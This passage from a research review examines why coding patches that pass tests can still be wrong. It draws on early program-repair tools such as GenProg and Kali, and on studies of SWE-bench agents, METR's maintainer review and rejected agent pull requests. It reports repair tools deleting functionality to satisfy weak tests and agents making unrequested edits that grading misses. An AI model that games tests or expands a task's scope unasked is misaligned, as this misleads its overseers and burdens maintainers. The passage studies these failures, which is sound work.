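Where the researchers could tell additions from omissions, 21 patches added behaviour and 4 omitted it. Thirteen of the 21 handled extra situations, for example with a special case or a safety check, and eight changed logic that the developer had left alone. If the sample is representative, about 8% of all accepted patches (27.3% of 29.6%) had added behaviour that PatchDiff could detect. The other 52 patches in the sample fit neither description, since a different fix can do more than the developer's on some inputs and less on others.

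An addition in this sense goes beyond the developer patch, but the task may still have implied it. Wang and colleagues therefore also used the issue, the tests and the repository to judge whether each patch was correct. They found 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct. Eight of the 22 were incorrect because of something the agent had added. In one Django task, the agent's patch fixed the bug and passed all the task's tests, but it also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates.

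The remaining 51 patches, two thirds of the sample, show how serious the oracle problem is. One issue in Matplotlib, another plotting library, reported an error when saving a figure to a file. An agent fixed this in a common way, by dropping the figure's link to its drawing surface when saving. With the developer patch, the figure still has the link after it is reloaded. The researchers could not decide whether losing the link was a fault, because the issue never mentions it.

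PatchDiff probably undercounts additions because it tests only functions that developer tests already call directly. It would miss a new command or class that nothing else uses. The three agents it examined are also old now, with resolve rates between 53% and 62%.

Goel and colleagues applied a similar comparison to 18 newer models, one edit at a time. For each unneeded code edit, a language model wrote several calls to the changed code. The researchers ran these calls on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the edit, and on the developer patch. They examined only edits that agents had made, so the counts don't include changes the agents failed to make. Of 3,559 edits, 1,263 (35%) produced behaviour that the developer patch also had but the task tests didn't check, and 408 (11%) made no difference on any call. Another 1,586 (45%) changed the program's behaviour, and on the calls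 that showed the change, the developer patch behaved like the agent's patch without the edit.

All 1,586 of these edits came from patches that had passed the task tests. That is about one edit for every four of the study's 6,728 accepted patches. As with PatchDiff's additions, the issues may have implied some of these edits.

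## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A plausible patch passes all available tests, whether or not it is correct. In the early 2010s, researchers in automated program repair usually counted every plausible patch as a repair. Others examined the patches more closely and found that nearly all were wrong, often because they removed the feature that the failing test used. Nobody had requested these removals, but they deleted behaviour rather than adding it, which complicates the idea that weak tests encourage agents to do too much.

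### How GenProg searches for a patch

The best-known early repair tool is GenProg, described in *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012). It repairs C programs using failing and passing tests, which correspond to fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The passing tests are essential. One of the faulty programs was a web server that an attacker could crash by sending a request with a negative length. A version of the server that ignores every request doesn't crash, so it passes the failing test, but a passing test that fetches an ordinary page rules it out.

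GenProg first records which statements each test runs, and concentrates on those that only the failing test reaches. It then makes 40 variants of the program by deleting statements at random, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. It never writes new code, because its designers assumed that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. Each variant receives a score:

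fitness = (passing tests of old behaviour) + 10 × (passing tests of the bug).

With five tests of old behaviour and one test of the bug, the faulty program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. GenProg discards variants that fail to compile or fail every test, favours those with high scores, combines them in pairs and mutates them again. It repeats this until a variant passes every test or ten rounds have passed.

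GenProg's winning variant typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the repair needs. Each round introduces random edits, and an edit that changes no test result doesn't lower the score, so extra edits accumulate. GenProg therefore finishes by discarding edits until removing any single remaining one would make a test fail. The final patches averaged 5.1 lines.

The discarded edits are an early example of the unneeded edits that Goel and colleagues measure in coding agents. They also show that extra edits can build up without any reward. They didn't affect GenProg's scoring, but its search kept producing them and nothing removed them until the end. A coding agent's behavior comes from training, not random mutation, but SWE-bench's grading doesn't remove extra edits either.

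In a second paper, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran an improved GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that it repaired 55 of the bugs at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing.

### Kali, a tool that only removes functionality

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches and examined others from two related tools, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

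They first reran the tests and found that only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches produced the correct output. The others had passed because the test scripts were faulty. Most of the scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the grader ran the test script with the patched version of PHP. A patch that broke PHP could therefore crash the script that was supposed to report the failure, and the grader counted some of these crashes as passes.

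Qi and colleagues then checked whether the plausible patches were correct and wrote new tests to expose the faults in those that weren't. They also counted the patches equivalent to a single deletion, including those that inserted a `return` or `exit` to skip the code after it.

| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
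|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Deletions passed the tests because the test that exposed a bug was often the only test of the feature that contained it. For example, libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage. The check rejected valid input in one test, but no test required it to reject anything. The tools removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

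Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues already knew about the deletions and considered some reasonable. Seven of the 16 patches in their paper only deleted code. One closed a security hole by disabling PHP's function for replacing single characters in text, and they pointed out that many systems can run in a "safe mode" with fewer features. That defence works when someone has chosen to give up the feature, but GenProg had no way to get anyone's approval.

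To test how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali. It can force an `if` statement to take the same branch every time, insert an early `return`, or delete a statement or block. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug, tries these changes on the top 500, and accepts a patch if every test passes. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the other tools found.

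Kali cannot write new logic, so its success showed that the other tools' pass counts were poor evidence that they could repair programs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) uses a Java version of Kali to detect weak test suites, and states that Kali is clearly not a repair technique. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, though. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a PHP bug that the developers fixed by removing an `if` statement, and Kali found an equivalent patch.

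Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, GenProg produced no patches. One likely reason is that it could not construct the correct ones. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), two later tools found correct patches for these bugs that GenProg, RSRepair and AE could not have produced.

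### Building patches with one test suite and judging them with another

Qi and colleagues had to analyse every patch individually. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a less laborious method borrowed from machine learning, which is to evaluate on held-out data. They had a repair tool build a patch using one test suite, then measured how many tests the patch passed in a second suite that the tool had never used.

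This required programs with two thorough test suites, so the study used 998 faulty versions of small programs written by students in an introductory C course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment descriptions. The test-generation tool KLEE produced most of the other suite from a correct solution, so that the tests covered every branch of that solution.

GenProg, guided by the instructor's tests, found plausible patches for about 60% of the programs that failed at least one of those tests. The median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests, as did the median patch from RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair. Patches overfitted more when the tools had fewer tests to work with. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it. This is worrying for mature software,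 which usually passes nearly all of its tests.

One assignment was to write a function, `med`, that returns the middle of three numbers. In this case the researchers reversed the roles of the two suites and gave GenProg the six generated tests. One of its patches introduced the rule that if the second number is smaller than the first, the function may return the third. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first:

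```c
med(2, 0, 1)   /* should return 1 */
```

The third number happens to be the right answer here, so the patched function passed all six tests. But it returns 8 for `med(6, 2, 8)`, where the student's faulty version had correctly returned 6.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether GenProg's clean-up step made its patches more correct. They found no significant difference in how many tests the patches passed before and after the clean-up. Others had suggested that the step would help, since a small patch has less room for special cases that satisfy only the known tests. In these programs, surplus edits were evidently not the main reason that patches were wrong. They may do more damage in larger software, where there is more to break.

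The students overfitted too. They could submit their programs as often as they liked, but saw only how many of the instructor's tests passed, not the tests themselves. Their final versions failed some of the held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. Overfitting to tests therefore doesn't require seeing them, at least with repeated feedback on the score.

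### How high the overfitting rates were

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites overfitting rates of 92 to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues studied, and of 73 to 81% for another set.

The first range appears to count bugs, not patches. RSRepair produced no correct patch for 22 of 24 bugs (92%), and GenProg produced none for 103 of 105 (98%). Those totals include bugs for which the tools found no plausible patch, which are not cases of overfitting. Among bugs with a plausible patch, the share without a correct one is still very high, at 16 of 18 for GenProg (89%), 8 of 10 for RSRepair (80%) and 24 of 27 for AE (89%).

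The range of 73 to 81% comes from a 2018 study by Lo, Le Goues and two co-authors. They examined tools that infer from the tests the conditions the repaired code must satisfy, then solve for code that meets them. These tools also overfit, even though they don't make random edits, so GenProg's random search cannot be the whole explanation.

### Attempted cures

Generating more tests to catch wrong patches runs into the oracle problem. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) used EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests by running a program and recording its current behaviour as correct. When the program has a bug, some of the tests expect the buggy behaviour. If an addition function wrongly subtracts whenever the first number is 10, EvoSuite may write a test that expects `add(10, 8)` to return 2, and a correct patch will fail that test.

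The researchers therefore couldn't require patches to pass every generated test. For jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they collected all the plausible patches it found in two hours and kept the one that failed the fewest generated tests. This amounts to choosing the patch that changes the program's behaviour least. They tested this method on the 27 bugs in the Defects4J database for which jGenProg alone had found a plausible patch. The method often selected a different patch, but it didn't replace any of the 22 wrong patches with a correct one.

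The method also made some results worse. jGenProg alone had found correct patches for the other five bugs, but with the new selection rule the final patch was wrong in 59 of 150 runs. A patch that fixes only part of a bug can change less behaviour than one that fixes all of it, so choosing the smallest change sometimes means choosing the incomplete fix. A scoring rule that penalized agents for every change in behaviour could have the same flaw.

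They used a different method for Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty `if` conditions by solving for a new one. They added the generated tests one at a time, and dropped any test that left Nopol unable to find a patch in the time allowed. Across 42 bugs, this turned one wrong patch into a correct one. The faulty program ran a block of code when `fa * fb >= 0.0`, and the developers changed `>=` to `>`. Nopol's original patch ran the old check only when the product was negative:

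```java
if (fa * fb < 0.0)
    if (fa * fb >= 0.0) { ... }
```

The two conditions can never both hold, so the patch disabled the block, much as Kali would have done. With the generated tests, Nopol changed the first condition to `fa * fb != 0.0` in 21 of 30 runs. Combined with the second condition, this is equivalent to the developers' fix.

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) explains why the tests helped so little. Let *B* be the set of inputs on which the original program misbehaves, and *P* the set of inputs on which the patch changes its behaviour. A perfect patch corrects the behaviour on every input in *B* and changes nothing else, so *P* = *B*. A patch can overfit by leaving some of *B* uncorrected, which is an incomplete fix, or by changing behaviour outside *B*, which is a regression. The generated tests record what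 the original program does. That behaviour is correct outside *B*, so the tests can catch regressions, and they reduced them for 16 of 19 bugs. They did little for incomplete fixes, because the behaviour they record inside *B* is wrong.

Another approach was to forbid suspicious edits. In 2016 Shin Hwei Tan and colleagues drew up a list of "anti-patterns", such as deleting a `return` statement or inserting an early exit, and prevented GenProg and a later tool, SPR, from using them. The resulting patches removed less functionality and were more likely to change the right part of the program. But a patch can avoid every forbidden edit and still be wrong. The list also targeted what those particular tools did, and a ban on deletions does not limit additions.

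DirectFix, from 2015, looks for the simplest repair. It translates the problem into logical conditions. Passing the tests is required, and keeping each part of the original code unchanged is optional. A solver satisfies all the required conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can, so the patch changes as little of the program as the tests permit. In its developers' experiments, DirectFix produced simpler repairs than an earlier tool, SemFix, and its repairs were less likely to break existing behaviour.

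DirectFix's results suggest that simplicity is a sensible way to choose among plausible patches. Simplicity is much weaker evidence that a given patch is correct, since a one-line deletion by Kali is about as simple as a patch can be and may still be wrong.

### Assessing patches with the developers' fix

Ye and colleagues generated tests from the program after the developers had fixed it, so the tests would not treat the bug as correct behaviour. A patch counted as overfitting if it failed any of these tests. They used 4.5 million tests to check 638 patches from 14 repair tools. People had already labelled each patch as correct or overfitting. The tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches labelled as overfitting (72%) and raised false alarms on 6 of the 257 labelled as correct. They also exposed ten patches that people had wrongly labelled as correct. Some of the false alarms came from inputs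 that the program was never meant to receive, and others came from flaws in the developers' fixes.

The 2025 and 2026 studies of SWE-bench mostly follow the same plan, but use language models to write the tests. They find far less overfitting than Qi and colleagues did. *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20% of accepted patches, whereas 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches (95%) were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the bugs differ and generated tests miss some faults a careful reader would find. Still, it suggests that most patches from today's agents pass because they fix the problem.

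All of this work measures only whether a patch behaves correctly, so it cannot detect extra edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

### Overfitting and scope creep

A patch can be right or wrong, and it can contain only an attempt at the requested fix or sprawl into unrequested changes. The examples so far include all four combinations:

| | Only the attempted fix | Sprawling |
|---|---|---|
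| Right | `parse_date` returns `None` for an empty string | The same fix, plus an input check, a leftover logging line and a renamed variable |
| Wrong | The libtiff patch removes the overflow check instead of correcting it | `format_price` handles a missing price, but prices lose their cents and there is a new `currency` option |

A weak test suite can accept all four patches. Stronger tests would reject the two wrong ones but still accept the `parse_date` patch with the extra edits, because it meets every requirement that tests could reasonably check. Measuring patch size would draw attention to the sprawling patches but miss the one that reopens a security hole in libtiff.

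Overfitting and scope creep are therefore different failures, although both can go unnoticed because no test covers the affected behaviour. They also overlap, as in the accepted patches that Wang and colleagues judged incorrect because of something the agent had added. Removing the additions might have fixed those patches, but it would not fix the libtiff patch, which has none.

The history of program repair only partly supports the strong claim that grading rewards unrequested changes. Test-based scoring did reward early repair tools for changing behaviour that nobody had asked them to change. But the tools mostly removed things, so a weak test suite does not by itself favour additions. Whether it favours removals or additions depends on which edits the patch-writer tends to try and on what the failing tests require. GenProg could only delete or rearrange existing code, and in many cases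 the program only had to stop crashing or rejecting an input. Deleting code is much less useful when a fail-to-pass test requires a new option or a specific result, but such a test doesn't reward adding more than the task needs.

Coding agents also have less opportunity than GenProg to exploit the tests. GenProg could run its tests on one variant after another and stop at the first that passed. An agent on SWE-bench can't do this with the hidden fail-to-pass tests, so when a wrong patch passes, the agent has probably misunderstood the issue or fixed only part of it. The agent can usually run the repository's existing tests, many of which are reused as pass-to-pass tests. It can therefore catch some extra edits that would have made it fail the task, and the extra edits that remain are mostly ones the grading tests don't detect.

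Training is closer to what Smith and colleagues' students faced. Over many rewarded attempts, the model can learn habits that suit the hidden tests better than they suit the request. Stronger tests should help more here than they helped GenProg, which had no correct patches to find. An agent can write any code, so if a test rejects a wrong patch, training can still reward a correct one. The same tests would not teach the agent to leave out a harmless rename, though.

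## What human reviewers accept and reject

A harmless rename passes the tests, but a reviewer can still object to it. If reviewers regularly rejected patches with unrequested changes, their decisions could show how much test-based grading misses. But reviewers disagree with each other and overlook faults, as program repair researchers found when they began asking people about patches.

### How people judged the patches of repair tools

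Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, tested how well people understood code that GenProg or a developer had patched. They recruited 41 students and 116 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 102 participants who reached a minimum score. Each participant read 23 extracts of 50 lines from C programs and answered a question about each, such as the value of a variable on a certain line. The extracts came from 32 real bugs and showed the faulty code, a developer's patch or GenProg's patch. Some of GenProg's patches included comments, written by another program, describing the change.

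Participants reached correct answers fastest on GenProg's patches with comments, taking 10.6% less time than on the faulty code. Developers' patches that projects had kept took them 20.9% longer than the faulty code. The share of correct answers did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch.

Code that is easy to follow can still be wrong. One of the bugs was in PHP's function for comparing two strings. The developer removed three lines from that function, whereas GenProg changed a different one, which trims unwanted characters from the ends of a string. Participants answered more accurately about GenProg's commented version than about the original code, and slightly less accurately about the developer's. Fry and colleagues regarded both patches as correct because both passed PHP's 8,471 regression tests. But GenProg's code, as they print it, seems to cut one character off every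 string, even when there is nothing to trim. Someone reporting a fault in string comparison would not be asking for that change. Participants had no occasion to object to it because they were asked only what the code did, not whether it should do it.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*, asked about acceptance directly. Their repair tool, PAR, fills in templates based on common human fixes, such as checking that a value exists before using it. For five bugs that both PAR and GenProg had patched, 17 graduate students and 68 developers ranked three unlabelled patches from most to least acceptable. The participants knew that all three passed the tests. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

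| Participants and bugs | Developer patch | PAR's patch | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all five bugs | 1.72 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Developers, all five bugs | 1.81 | 1.82 | 2.36 |
| Students, Rhino bug 114493 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Developers, Rhino bug 114493 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

On average, both students and developers preferred PAR's patches to GenProg's, but they disagreed about one bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter. Rhino looked up a list entry by its number and crashed if the number was out of range. PAR's patch checked the range first. GenProg's patch replaced the lookup with a default value, which Kim and colleagues present as an example of a nonsensical patch. The students ranked GenProg's patch last, but the developers ranked it above PAR's.

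A second survey covered all 43 patches from the two tools. In each of 965 comparisons, a participant saw one tool's patch next to the human-written patch for the same bug. Participants found PAR's patch at least as acceptable as the human one in 49% of its comparisons, and GenProg's in 32%.

In *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, Monperrus (2014) strongly disagreed with key points of Kim and colleagues' work. Monperrus argued that a repair can be understandable, correct or complete, and that these aims may conflict depending on how people will use it. For example, a patch that keeps a server running overnight can be ugly, but maintainers may have to work with a permanent patch for years. Acceptability is also a poor substitute for correctness when reviewers don't know the project. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants probably didn't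 know the code they ranked, so they had to guess what its maintainers would want.

Wrong patches can also mislead the people who read them. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao and colleagues (2014) gave 95 participants bugs to fix, along with either the location of the bug or a generated patch. People given good patches fixed more bugs correctly than those given only the location, but people given poor patches did worse than if they had seen no patch, evidently because they had trouble recognizing which patches to discard.

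### How far to trust one judge

Researchers who build a repair tool often label its patches as correct or incorrect themselves, although they have an interest in the result. In 2019 Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues compared such labels with the independent judgments of 35 professional developers on 189 patches from eight tools. Most of the labels matched the developers' judgments. Automatically generated tests were less reliable and missed most of the patches that the developers considered wrong. Self-interest therefore doesn't seem to bias researchers' labels much, at least when the question is whether a patch is correct.

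Judging whether a patch is acceptable is harder, and a single reviewer's judgment is less reliable. In Fry and colleagues' study, students answered an average of 53.8% of the questions correctly, even though each concerned just 50 lines of code. In Kim and colleagues' study, students and developers ranked two patches for the same bug in opposite orders. Such disagreements are likely to be worse for unrequested changes, since Herbold and colleagues found that people often can't agree on which lines belong to a fix.

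It helps to use several reviewers and to hide who wrote each patch. Including some patches that a project has already accepted can show how strict the reviewers are.

### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study with the last two of these precautions. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. These three repositories supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

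The maintainers worked on GitHub, in copies of the repositories as they stood when the issues were open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. Nearly all the patches had passed the task tests, and METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this shortcut, the maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

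METR mixed 47 developer patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, into the set that maintainers reviewed. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these developer patches. On average, they rated them 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably about details.

METR therefore treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate one could expect and divided by it:

adjusted rate = share of an agent's patches accepted / 0.68.

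If the maintainers would accept 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Resolve rates need no adjustment, because every developer patch passes the tests. The adjustment reduces the average gap between the agents' resolve rates and their acceptance rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. These gaps imply that the agents resolved about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or about 33% after the adjustment.

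The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of sound patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unsound one. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which by the same arithmetic puts the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The tests clearly accept more patches than these maintainers would, but the 24.2-point difference is only a rough estimate.

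It also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so its figure may reflect either unusually high standards in that project or a strict reviewer.

The gap grew by 9.6 points a year with newer models, as one might expect if years of selecting models for high test scores had encouraged sprawling patches. But the evidence for a trend is weak. When METR considered only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

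### How much of the gap is about scope

The maintainers used three main categories for rejected patches. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't properly fix the issue. "Breaks other code" meant that it changed unrelated code and broke it. "Code quality" meant that it was verbose, ignored the project's standards or had similar faults.

An unrequested change could lead to any of these verdicts. If it broke something, it belonged under "breaks other code". If it worked but a maintainer disliked it, they would probably have put it under "code quality", along with bad style and requested fixes that were just too long. Each rejection had one main reason, so a patch that failed to fix the bug and also rewrote a neighbouring function would probably count only as a core functionality failure.

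Before review, METR also deleted the debugging files that agents often leave behind, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. That was fair to the agents, but it hid one of the most obvious kinds of unrequested change from reviewers. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can undo a rename in a few minutes if a reviewer dislikes it. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

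The study shows that agents with similar test results can differ in ways that maintainers care about. Among the patches that passed the tests and went to review, 60 came from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three models' resolve rates would be almost equal. But GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

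This supports the weak claim, because the tests passed many patches that maintainers would have sent back, some for verbosity or for damage to unrelated code. It doesn't show how many of those patches contained unrequested changes, and it can't test the strong claim. A follow-up study could show some maintainers an agent's full patch and others the same patch without its unneeded edits, which would at least measure how much reviewers mind those edits. FrontierCode already uses rubrics to include maintainers' standards in its grading.

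### Reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests

Agents also submit pull requests to real projects, where maintainers can ask for revisions and have to maintain the code they accept. Most studies of these pull requests use AIDev, a public collection of submissions by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, largely from the first seven months of 2025. The studies' results therefore overlap and describe agents that are now old.

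Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the discussions of 353 rejected pull requests. In 126 (35.7%), they found clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or being inactive for a while. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. Peralta and colleagues didn't count rejections over scope separately, but their figures show that a rejection is often weak evidence about the patch.

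Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) used finer categories in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, which examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. "Too large" was the main reason for rejecting eight of the agents' 545 pull requests (1.5%), seven of them by Claude Code. In one case the contributor closed the pull request, apologized for its size and promised to split it up. None of the human pull requests fell into this category, but only 41 of them came with any explanation, compared with 169 of the agents', so the contrast is weaker than it looks. If size were the reason for about 5% of explained human rejections, as it was for the agents, there would still be about a 14% chance of finding none among 41.

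*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 of 562 rejections under "unwanted feature", its closest category to unrequested changes. The category includes excessive or unnecessary changes, and one maintainer complained that a pull request was "a LOT to review". But it also includes a pull request that newer work had replaced, so fewer than 24 rejections were about scope. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) looked only at bug fixes, where an unrequested change should be easiest to spot. It found 14 reasons for rejection, and none was scope. Reviewers rejected only one fix for breaking existing behaviour.

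| Study | Rejections by agents | Closest category to scope | Rejections in it | No reason or no human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | Too large | 8 (1.5%) | 376 |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | Unwanted feature | 24 (4.3%) | 228 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | Breaking change | 1 (0.3%) | 151 |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | None | Not counted | 117 |

Maintainers thus seldom cite scope as their reason for rejecting a pull request. These numbers may understate how often scope matters, because many maintainers close a pull request without comment, and the studies generally record only one main reason for each. A maintainer who sees that the build failed need not also mention an unwanted rename. The numbers could also overstate the role of scope, since "too large" can describe a pull request in which every line was requested.

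Sorting the reasons is itself a matter of judgement. Researchers often measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Ehsani and colleagues' annotators started at 0.55 and reached 0.91 after they discussed their differences and refined the categories. Abujadallah and colleagues reported 0.605, and a third person had to help settle 93 of their 306 cases. A count as small as eight or 24 could easily change with different annotators.

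Patch size is less direct evidence. Across 33,596 pull requests by agents, Ehsani and colleagues found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger. The difference is modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one would change more lines nearly 59% of the time. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites another study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. But *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports no significant link between merging and the number of files or directories changed, after accounting for the number of commits. Even a strong link might only mean that harder tasks need larger patches and are merged less often.

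### What a merge shows

Maintainers' decisions also depend on who submits a patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a two-line deletion that an agent proposed to crewAI, a Python project, under a bot account. The proposal stalled. Four weeks later a developer submitted the same deletion, which another contributor approved after seven minutes and which was merged seven minutes later. In the five repositories where the paper makes this comparison, 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones were merged. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the submitter, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%.

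Many accepted pull requests receive little attention. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the agent pull requests that were merged were merged within six minutes of being created. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had requested or made a change. An unrequested change in such a pull request may have been merged because nobody looked closely, so a merge is weak evidence that the maintainers wanted everything in the pull request.

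Problems that reviewers miss may show up later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how often a merged pull request needed a fix within 30 days. They looked for later pull requests in the same repository that were labeled "fix" and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one corrected the earlier change. A person rechecked 60 of the fixes the model identified and found that 54 were right.

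Of 2,012 merged pull requests by agents, 74 (3.68%) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 (2.34%) by people over the same period, a difference of about 13 per thousand. Within repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Over a longer period, the agent that wrote the original change also submitted the fix in 69.6% of cases.

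These extra fixes could come from unrequested edits that broke something or from incomplete fixes, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't separate the two. Their comparison with human work also didn't adjust for the size or type of the change. When they compared the agents' pull requests with each other, they adjusted for the number of files and found that a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. That might only be because hard tasks need more commits before the merge and more fixes after it.

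## How test-based grading could reward extra changes

Human reviewers and test suites both miss many unrequested changes. A stronger claim is that agents also score higher by making them. This claim depends on three premises: most extra edits don't lower an agent's score, some turn a failure into a pass, and scores influence which models companies build and people use. The second premise is the hardest to support.

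### Most extra edits go unpunished

Goel and colleagues found that, on average, 11% of the code edits in an accepted patch on SWE-bench Verified were unnecessary. Most of these edits changed the program's behaviour, but the patches still passed.

However, the study included only accepted patches, so it left out any patch with an extra edit that broke a pass-to-pass test. The 11% is therefore evidence that many extra edits pass grading, but it doesn't measure how many others caused an agent to fail the task.

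*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an unrequested change that substantially lowered a coding agent's score. The author gave four agents a file of project rules, including one about idempotency keys, which are labels that let a server recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. One agent applied the rule to routes (addresses where the server accepts requests) that the task had not named. The agent's own tests passed, but the hidden tests never send such a key, so the ones that checked the task's stated requirements failed. That agent's pass rate fell by a third, while the other three lost less than 2.5 percentage points with the same file and tests. The author considers the agent's reading of the file defensible, so even a reasonable guess about scope can substantially lower an agent's score.

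### When an extra edit raises the score

Suppose that an agent passes a task with probability *p* when it makes only the requested changes. Let *g* be the chance that an extra edit turns a failure into a pass, and *b* the chance that it turns a pass into a failure. The extra edit then changes the expected score by

Δ = (1 − p)g − pb.

This is the same Δ as in the strong claim, split into what the agent gains and what it loses.

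This example assumes *p* = 0.8, *g* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.01. These values are only illustrative, because studies of coding agents have not yet measured *g* or *b*. Without extra edits, the agent would fail 20 of 100 tasks. The edits make two of those tasks pass but make 0.8 of the other 80 fail, so the score rises by 0.012, or 1.2 tasks in 100. If *b* were 0.04, the edits would make 3.2 tasks fail and the score would fall by 0.012.

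| Pass rate without extra edits (p) | Change in score if b = 0.01 | Change in score if b = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.045 | +0.030 |
| 0.80 | +0.012 | −0.012 |
| 0.95 | −0.0045 | −0.033 |

The incentive shrinks as *p* rises, because a better agent has fewer failures that extra edits could fix and more passes that they could break. The gain disappears when *p* reaches g/(g + b), which is about 0.91 for the smaller value of *b* and 0.71 for the larger. The 18 models in Goel and colleagues' study resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of their tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so the best of them would gain almost nothing even with the smaller *b*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the leading systems now solve almost every task on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, so extra edits could hardly raise their scores there.

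The formula does not include the time it takes to review the edits. If each extra edit took a maintainer ten minutes to read, 100 of them would take nearly 17 hours, but the agent in the first example would still score higher for making them.

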